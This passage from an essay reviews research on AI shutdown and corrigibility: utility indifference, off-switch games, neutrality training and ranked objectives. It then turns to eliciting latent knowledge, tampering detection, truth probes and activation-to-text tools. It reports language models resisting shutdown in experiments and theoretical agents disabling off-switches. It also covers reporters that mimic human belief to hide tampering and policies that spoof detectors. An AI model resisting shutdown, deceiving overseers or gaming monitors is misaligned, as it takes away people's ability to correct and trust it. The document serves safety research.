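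One possible repair is to use the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal. A helper that kept the agent's measured ability low would then also keep it from achieving its main goal. But under the stepwise baseline, the agent can still stay idle and leave the work to a helper with the same goal. Another proposal is to add an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the helper exists, so that creating the helper changes what the agent can attain. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objected that this requires a general definition of a helper. That seems avoidable, since defining the reward only requires identifying the earlier state. His other objection is harder to answer. Because the agent incurs no further penalty once the helper exists, the penalty for creating it would have to exceed the penalties the agent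 would incur without it.

A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compares the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, so the commenter expects that a robust penalty will need to include many details about its environment. Another commenter replied that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. The SafeLife results support the point about scaling, but they don't address the argument about helpers, because the experiment did not test agents that could design a helper.

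## Shutdown and correction signals

Any objective a designer chooses may turn out to be wrong, so people need a way to stop the system. Suppose the diamond's owner gives the guard system a shutdown button. When the owner wants the system to stop, they press the button, which sends a signal along a wire to the system. The system's objective can refer to the signal it receives, to the physical press, or to the owner's wish. The signal is an observation, whereas the press and the wish are facts about the world that the system has to infer. The three usually occur together, but a thief could press the button, someone could cut the wire, or a misleading report could persuade the owner not to press.

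*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. The paper studies shutdown as the simplest kind of correction and seeks a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

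### Cancelling the value of a press

In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, receives an observation o, and then takes a second action a₂. The set Press contains the observations that indicate someone has pressed the shutdown button, so the objective refers to the signal. The function U_N describes the agent's normal goal, and U_S rewards it for shutting down.

The simplest design uses U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. Suppose the guard expects a normal utility of 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The guard can lower that chance to 0.1 by hiding bad news from the owner, or raise it to 0.9 by behaving alarmingly. Either action reduces normal utility by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

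| First action | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 15 | With a correction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the owner alone | 6.0 | 12.5 | **10** |
| Hide bad news | **8.3** | 9.6 | 9 |
| Behave alarmingly | 2.7 | **14.4** | 9 |

The guard works to prevent the press when shutdown is worth too little, and to cause it when shutdown is worth too much. Setting the value at exactly 10 would work here, but only until the guard's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a method from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, where the problem is an AI that might seize the detonator meant to destroy it. Their utility function is

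U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press

with the correction term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | o not in Press; a₁] − E[U_S | o in Press; a₁]

E is the expected value when the first action is a₁. The first part of f gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

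Suppose again that shutdown is worth 2. If the guard leaves the owner alone, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. If it hides bad news, f is 9 − 2 = 7, and a press and no press are both worth 9. The chance of a press no longer affects the total, so the guard won't give up any value to change it. Once the signal arrives, the second action can't alter f, and the guard does best by shutting down.

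### What an indifferent agent neglects

With the correction term, the value of a first action is its expected normal utility if nobody presses the button. The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press it, much as a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will never change. It has no motive to keep the button working or to pass the shutdown on to other systems.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery. Suppose a feature to stop the machines on a shutdown signal would lower normal utility from 10 to 9.99, and that if the machines kept running after a press, U_S would be −1,000. Without the feature, f rises to 1,010 and the total is still 10, so the agent leaves it out. It would do the same however small the loss of normal utility and however great the damage. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows that utility indifference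 can still produce an agent that follows shutdown instructions, but only by assuming that people stay well enough informed and keep the ability to shut down the agent and any helpers.

The correction term can even give the agent a reason to have the button pressed. In another example, a coin toss gives the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so f gives the agent 10 after a press too, and its expected utility rises to 10. An agent like this might arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive in those cases so that people would press it.

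According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the problem with the machinery but makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer that the agent has an incentive to protect, although a hostile environment could still break it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it, and an extension covers any new agents it creates.

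### The press as evidence

An agent could also obey the button because a press is evidence about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small assistance game in which a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot's objective is the plan's real value to the human, which only the human knows.

Suppose the plan is worth 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the human stops the plan when it is bad, and the average is 2.4. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 1.96 on average.

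But a robot that is certain the plan is worth 4 would expect only 3.6 from waiting for this fallible human, so it would disable the switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) examine this dependence on human error further in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also examines it, and proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

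The agent's uncertainty has to cover the right possibilities. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that aims for people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain only about what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes the objection precise with an example of a programming error. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate the risky value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty system therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, and prefers it whatever the human's instructions reveal about θ. In 5% of all cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the true result is −50, which lowers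 the average by 2.5. Since no result is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

Adding a shutdown button after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty system expects more reward from continuing. The mistake here is in the reward function rather than in the system's model of how the human behaves, though Carey notes that a wrong prior could do the same harm. If programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. The resulting value is 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This benefit disappears if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the button. A simple form of utility indifference, which rewards the system for being shut down, stops it from taking that route if the detour slightly reduces its reward. It doesn't stop the system if the detour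 slightly increases its reward, for example by letting it use the button for spare parts.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic, and argues that an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so many agents should want to comply once they receive it. This is a fair criticism of arguments based only on what agents want before anyone asks them to stop. But it wouldn't help with Carey's faulty system, which considers no value of θ that would make its plan look bad.

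Experiments with language models suggest that clear instructions make models much more likely to allow a shutdown. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept working in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72%, respectively. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three models stopped resisting completely when told exactly how to allow the shutdown. Much of the resistance may therefore reflect conflicting instructions, since the models also had a task to finish. None of these tasks could cause serious harm, so the results provide little evidence about high-stakes shutdowns.

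### When the assistant sees more than the human

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

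| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the off switch even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

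If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. It would be natural to expect deference to increase steadily between these extremes as the human learns more, but Garber and colleagues show that it need not. In a second example there are three equally likely versions. Code of type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. The averages are as follows:

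| What the human sees | Assistant always waits | Assistant runs type A at once and waits on type B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first digit of the version | **1.00** | 0.83 |
| The full version number | 1.17 | **1.33** |

A human who sees the full version number can block type B code on version 1.0 and allow it on other versions. To do this, the human must also know that the code is type B, which the assistant can signal by waiting only when it is. Giving the human better information therefore leads the assistant to defer less. In other examples, giving the assistant less information has the same effect.

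An assistant that can report everything it sees can always defer to the human. In the first example, telling the human which code it has raises the average payoff from waiting to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But if the assistant can report only part of what it sees, more communication can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message changes the assistant's best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, so when the assistant bypasses the human, it does so for the human's benefit as the model measures it. This becomes dangerous if the payoff leaves out something the human cares about. The model also covers only a single decision and doesn't count the demand on the human's attention.

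### Neutrality about the time of shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Theorems about why this is hard generally assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. An agent would have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). It could prefer good work to bad work over ten hours, but would have no preference between any ten-hour trajectory and any twenty-hour one, and would choose between them at random.

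With some further conditions, POST implies *neutrality*, which means the agent never gives anything up to change the chances of being shut down at different times. In one test question from the experiments, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then drop to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would do it. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately and leaves the chances alone, because both scores would fall.

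To train such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, place an agent in the same small world many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and, in ten earlier runs, the agent chose the long trajectory eight times and the short one twice. The multiplier is now 0.9³ = 0.73 for the long trajectory and 0.9⁻³ = 1.37 for the short one. The agent earns most by mixing the two lengths equally and doing its best at each.

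*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) had tried this on simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks and tested them on new gridworlds, where the agents chose between the lengths fairly evenly and collected 11–18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models on questions like the one about the speech, although the models had trained only on choices that didn't involve chance.

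| Model | Average probability of interfering | Questions on which interfering was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could choose to delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it chose this option from 91% to 47%, which is still far from reliable. All of these models picked from a written list of options, so the experiments don't show how they would behave if they had to find a way to interfere themselves.

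Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. If an agent could collect a thousand times more coins by staying on longer, a fully neutral agent would still choose the short trajectory half the time. The 11–18% gain doesn't address this objection, because that measure compares an agent only with the best result at its chosen length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and plan to test Thornley's claim that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense.

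### Five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes rewarding deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with the largest weight on deference.

| Objective | Score | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | The assistant's action |
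| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | The assistant's beliefs |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, otherwise −1 | The true state and the assistant's observation |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores | The assistant's beliefs |
| Task | The value of what happens | The true state |

For example, with weights of 100, 30, 10, 5 and 1 and task scores between −1 and 1, acting without approval loses 200 points. The other four scores can gain at most 30 + 20 + 5 + 2 = 57, so the assistant waits, even when it knows more than the human. This avoids the exceptions Garber and colleagues found. Nayebi proves that the assistant is corrigible in a one-round game. The result benefits the human only if the human refuses whenever the available evidence suggests the plan would do harm.

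The guarantee for longer games is much weaker. It limits the probability of failure when the assistant has learned the five scores imperfectly, but it requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with the sum of the weights and with the value placed on the future. Given the sizes the weights must have, these conditions can hold only if the assistant values a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now (γ < 0.1). Nayebi's proof that helpers obey assumes that they inherit the same five objectives, so it doesn't cover helpers that an attacker has altered. Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

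To calculate the scores in practice, Nayebi suggests checking truthfulness against, for instance, retrieved documents, and using an ordinary reward model for the task. Both objectives would then depend on observations again.

### False presses, blocked presses and misled operators

The designs have different weak points when the signal, the press and the owner's wish do not match. The table applies each design to the guard in the diamond room.

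| Design | A thief presses the button | The button could stop working | The owner has false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The guard shuts down | The guard pays nothing to break or repair it, but may take it apart for a small gain | The guard doesn't correct the owner if that costs anything |
| Off-switch game | The guard can ignore the press if it recognises the thief | The guard protects the button while it expects to learn from it | The guard may override the owner |
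| Neutrality | The guard shuts down | As for utility indifference | The guard won't pay to deceive the owner about when to press, but may exaggerate its work |
| Ranked objectives | The guard obeys, and would also act on a forged approval | The guard loses points for any change to the switch, even a repair | The guard can't lie, but can leave things out |

The thief example shows that the requirements conflict. Locking the button away from intruders lowers the chance of a press, so an indifferent or neutral guard won't devote any resources to a lock. An objective that referred to the owner's wish would justify the lock and let the guard ignore the thief. But the guard would then have to judge which presses express that wish, and if it had an error like the one in Carey's example, it could dismiss the owner's press as a mistake.

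## Asking the model what it knows about the state

When the system hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, it fools the owner but is not fooled itself. To choose that plan, it had to predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond whatever happened to the real one, so the system probably contains the information the owner lacks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of getting at such information ELK, after the title of their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organization that works on the theory of AI alignment.

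This approach combines observation-based and world-state-based objectives. People still judge the outcomes, but they use answers drawn from the model's own representation of the state as well as what a camera shows.

### The predictor and the reporter

The report's example is a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions that lead to high-scoring videos. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the search may select one that swaps the diamond for a fake.

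Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a predictor "knows". They consider only clear cases, in which the predictor is more accurate because its computations track a simple fact about the world. For example, a predictor that correctly forecasts how a fake diamond will look on camera very likely tracks whether the real diamond is there.

To extract this fact, engineers attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that receives the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers accurately reflect the information in the predictor, people can reject every plan for which the answer is no, even if they can't work out how the tampering would be done.

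The reporter has to learn from questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault for a while, so that any tampering it attempts is obvious. Two very different reporters could result:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room.
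- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens in the room | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a photograph with a visible edge | No | No |
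| A thief leaves a perfect photograph | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and on those the two reporters agree. More labels don't help, because the human simulator matches every label a person gives. It computes h(v, a), the answer a person would give after seeing video v and actions a, and each label is a value of h. The direct translator matches the labels only when people are right, so if they sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, for the same reason that Demski's hypothesis about the labellers' records did.

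The system's behavior depends on which reporter results from training. In the diamond room, the system guards the diamond if its score is based on the direct translator's answer, but hangs the photograph if its score is based on the human simulator's answer, as it did when the score depended on the picture.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training method produces a human simulator. The breaker's world can be unlikely as long as it is consistent. The researchers chose this strict standard because methods that work on today's models might fail suddenly on much more capable ones.

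One remedy is to hide a second camera, never ask the predictor to forecast its footage, and show that footage to the people who label the data. They will notice some fakes that fool the first camera, and a reporter that simulates a viewer of the first camera alone will get those cases wrong. But training could then produce a reporter that works out what both cameras would show and what a person would conclude from them. This may take little extra computation, and a capable predictor could infer that the second camera exists. Some tampering might also fool every sensor. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from early 2022, ARC asks for methods that work even if a convincing simulation has replaced everything the cameras and machinery connect to.

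Better labels can also come from a person who secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then reports truthfully what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right. Even that reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

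AI assistants could teach people more physics, but it may be impractical for them to teach everything the predictor knows. Training can give a predictor knowledge without producing an explanation of it, and producing one might take far more computation than training the predictor did. ARC therefore suspected that better data would not be enough, and that training would have to take account of how the reporter computes its answers.

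A *complexity penalty* is a simple way to do this. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a preference for simple reporters should favour the translator. This can fail when the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. Suppose a human simulator takes 10,000 lines of code for any predictor. A direct translator might take 1,000 lines if the predictor represents solid objects, but 20,000 if it represents only atoms and fields, in which case the penalty selects the human simulator.

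Training could instead penalize reporters that use the later steps of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, while the direct translator could use the earlier step that determines where the diamond is. But it is sometimes possible to tell what people will believe before it is possible to tell what is true. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first makes the camera show an undisturbed diamond forever, and who will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early can answer yes as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are bound to think so.

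*Consistency checks* compare a reporter's answers across different situations. Take two recordings with almost the same actions, in which a photograph slips and reveals its edge in one but not in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first, which ought to look suspicious to anyone comparing the two answers. If the comparisons are random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other answers its current one must agree with, so honesty might be the easiest way to pass. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to produce whatever story passes the checks people can apply. If those checks depend only on human knowledge, the effort of passing them might not grow with the size of the predictor, whereas the effort of translating the predictor would. Christiano and colleagues describe this reply as far from conclusive and think that some check might still give honesty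 a large advantage.

None of this shows that ELK is hard in practice. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer them. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of finding a solution that works even in the worst case.

### Flagging predictions made for unusual reasons

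A year later, ARC was working on a method that requires much less of the reporter. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The method first finds an explanation, in terms of the model's own computations, of why the model predicts a steady image of a diamond in these cases. When the model predicts such an image in a new case, the method then tests whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, the system flags the prediction as an anomaly.

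Suppose the normal explanation for the steady image of the diamond is that light reflects from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the video doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does. The image is then steady because the robber built the copy to match. If someone puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the explanation fails at an earlier step, because the light comes from paper.

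The method needs no labelled examples of successful tampering, and nobody has to translate the predictor's variables into human ones. However, it needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. Putting the diamond behind thick glass also changes how its image reaches the camera, so a detector that flagged every new mechanism would reject this plan along with the photograph.

ARC proposed some easier problems for testing the idea. One uses Conway's Game of Life, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across a grid of cells. In the training data, one sensor always fires exactly 200 steps after another because a single glider passes both. The task is to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. Another problem is to detect inputs that trigger a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model.

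The main obstacle is that nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation", or a way to find explanations for large networks. ARC has since concentrated on the more concrete goal of using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it does something. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes methods for doing this without waiting for the behavior to happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together once in 10¹⁸ cases, so random testing would take about that many trials to find a catastrophe. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the events were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total. ARC expects most real explanations to be far too complicated for people to read, so algorithms would have to use them.

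In June 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano returned to lead ARC later that year, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets: that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The programme still aims at the knowledge inside models, but for now it offers no objective that a developer could use.

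### Four tests of tampering detection

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets in which several measurements of an outcome can all be positive even though the outcome did not occur. They call these cases *fake positives*. In *real positives*, every measurement is positive and the outcome did occur.

| Dataset | Input | Measurements | Source of fake positives |
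|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a protector and a robber alter a list that contains a diamond | Its greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | Look-alike objects or altered checks |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI that has to reach a profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
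| Text properties | A text and a list of conditional instructions for rewriting it | Three properties of the rewritten text | Other instructions add similar properties |
| Function correctness | A problem, a program and 5–10 tests | The results of the tests | Errors that the tests miss |

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, in which they sometimes don't. A detection method may use the measurements from both parts but never the true outcomes in the untrusted part. This imitates a situation in which a developer understands what an AI is doing at first but loses track as training makes it more capable.

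Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. Most of their detection methods then add a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. To estimate an upper limit for these scores, they also trained probes and whole models on the true outcomes.

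One simple baseline trains a model on the trusted cases alone and hopes that it has learned about the outcome and not about the measurements. The more elaborate methods use the untrusted cases too:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses cases in which the measurements disagree. If a fake has the hardness of a diamond but not the shine, something has gone wrong, and nobody needs the true label to see it. The probe learns to separate these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also react to tampering that fools every measurement. About 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted cases in the diamond dataset have such disagreements.
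- *Dirtiness probing* learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives look stranger to the model than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* finds the direction in the model's activity that separates cases with all measurements positive from the rest, and removes it. It then trains a probe on trusted cases, which has to rely on some other trace of the outcome.
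- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model but leaves out part of the data on the combined measurement, so that the model has less opportunity to connect signs of tampering to that prediction.

The methods did best on the diamond dataset, where four of them beat the simple baselines. They fell well short of the ceiling according to the paper's detailed results, but nearly matched it according to its summary and discussion. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the generated stories and beat the baselines on text properties, but remained far from the ceiling on both. On the stories, some probes that learned from trusted cases ranked fake positives above real ones. On function correctness, no method closed much of the large gap between the baselines and the ceiling.

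The failure on programs may be weak evidence against the methods. The model did not predict the test results well, and a probe can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. It ranked a passing test above a failing one 77% of the time, compared with 97% for the measurements in the diamond dataset. The programs also contain no failed attempts at tampering, which the best method relies on as evidence.

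These successes are also limited, because Roger and colleagues wrote the fakes themselves and no AI in their experiments was trying to evade detection. They recommended testing the methods against a system that earns more reward by evading the detector, as any system does when its objective includes the detector's reading.

### Finding truth without trusted labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) tries to do without labels by searching a model's internal activity for a quantity with the logical properties of truth. If p(x) is the probe's probability that statement x is true, then p(x) and p(not x) should add up to 1, and they should not both be one half.

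Truth has this property, but so do the beliefs of a coherent person. Suppose someone who has seen the photograph is certain that the diamond is in the room. A probe for "this person believes the statement" gives 1 to "the diamond is in the room" and 0 to "the diamond is not in the room", which also add up to 1. The condition excludes incoherent answers, but it doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a coherent person. As with consistency checks, the result depends on which quantities are easy to find in the network.

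Bengio and colleagues (2025) instead propose building the distinction between truth and belief into the model from the start. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would treat what people say as evidence about hidden facts rather than as text to imitate. For example, it would take "The guard said that the diamond is in the room" as an observation and represent "the diamond is in the room" as a latent variable that may be true or false.

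Suppose the system considers the two possibilities equally likely before the guard speaks. The guard would claim that the diamond is there 95% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it isn't, perhaps because of the photograph. After the claim, the probability that the diamond is there is

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.61

A model that imitates the guard would answer yes, whereas this one would answer that it is only slightly more likely than not. The system can therefore disagree with everyone whose words it learned from. The weak point is the 60%, because the system has to learn how often people make false claims from data that contain few reliable examples of undiscovered frauds. If it assumes that guards are almost never wrong, its estimate of the truth will be close to a simulation of what guards believe. The 60% plays the same role as the likelihood in direct learning,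 which a designer had to supply.

Researchers can test lie-detection methods on models they have deliberately made dishonest, because they then know when the model is lying. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a November 2025 study of this kind, which covers both lie detection and ways to elicit honesty. According to *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field on Astral Codex Ten, one family of detailed maps of models' internals generally did no better than simpler methods when used for tasks such as lie detection.

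### Internal readings as rewards

If a probe can read a model's confidence in a claim, developers can use that reading as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to produce fewer *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models make up. This is a working example of a belief-based reward, because the score depends on the model's internal estimate.

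The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers questions that call for long factual replies. One probe finds the individual claims in a reply, and another estimates the probability that each is a hallucination.
2. When that probability is high, the model receives the claim again and has to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes estimate the probability that the retraction or correction has fixed the problem. This estimate, multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic, is the reward.
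4. Reinforcement learning makes the successful responses more likely.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web to check claims. Once trained, they cost about 90 times less per rewarded response than Gemini did. The final system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, without doing worse on standard benchmarks. Most of this reduction came from using the probes while the system was running. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model hallucinating less by itself, 35 from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 from the corrections themselves. These figures depend on generating 32 candidate corrections each time and using the probes to choose the best.

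During training, the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore can't raise its reward by changing how it represents its own claims. It can still do so by changing the text, so training might favour phrasings that the frozen copy misclassifies as sound corrections, which would be a form of spoofing. A probe that gives useful readings during ordinary use can become less reliable once a model is trained against it.

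The second feature is the simplicity of the probes. Prasad and colleagues point out that a large reward model can fit limited data in many ways, and they expect simple probes on existing features to leave fewer alternatives. This is close to the complexity penalty for reporters, and it should work when the model already has a feature that nearly matches what the labels describe. It doesn't help if "Gemini would find support for this" is as easy to read from the model's activity as "this is true". Web search makes that less of a problem for facts about history or biology, which Gemini can look up, than for whether the diamond is really there when the photograph looks perfect. The reward also depends on the model's beliefs being right. If the model is confidently mistaken about a date, a probe that reads its confidence may not correct the error.

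### Translating a model's activity into text

A probe tests only for what its designers chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that produces open-ended descriptions of a model's internal activity. One copy of a language model turns a vector of that activity into a passage of text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction accurate.

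The training uses no human judgements about what the model believes, so it doesn't directly reward simulating those judgements, but it doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions either. If the first copy wrote "the diamond is safe" whenever the picture showed a diamond, and the second copy decoded the phrase accordingly, the reconstruction would be just as good. The lamp on the safe had the same ambiguity, since swapping the names of its hidden states changed no prediction. Both copies begin as ordinary language models, which presumably makes it easier for them to use words in their usual senses.

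The descriptions became more informative during training, by several quantitative measures. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods. Other tools read out single concepts instead of passages of text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present, as an early result, an improved "lens" that more reliably picks out the intermediate variables a model uses in its reasoning.

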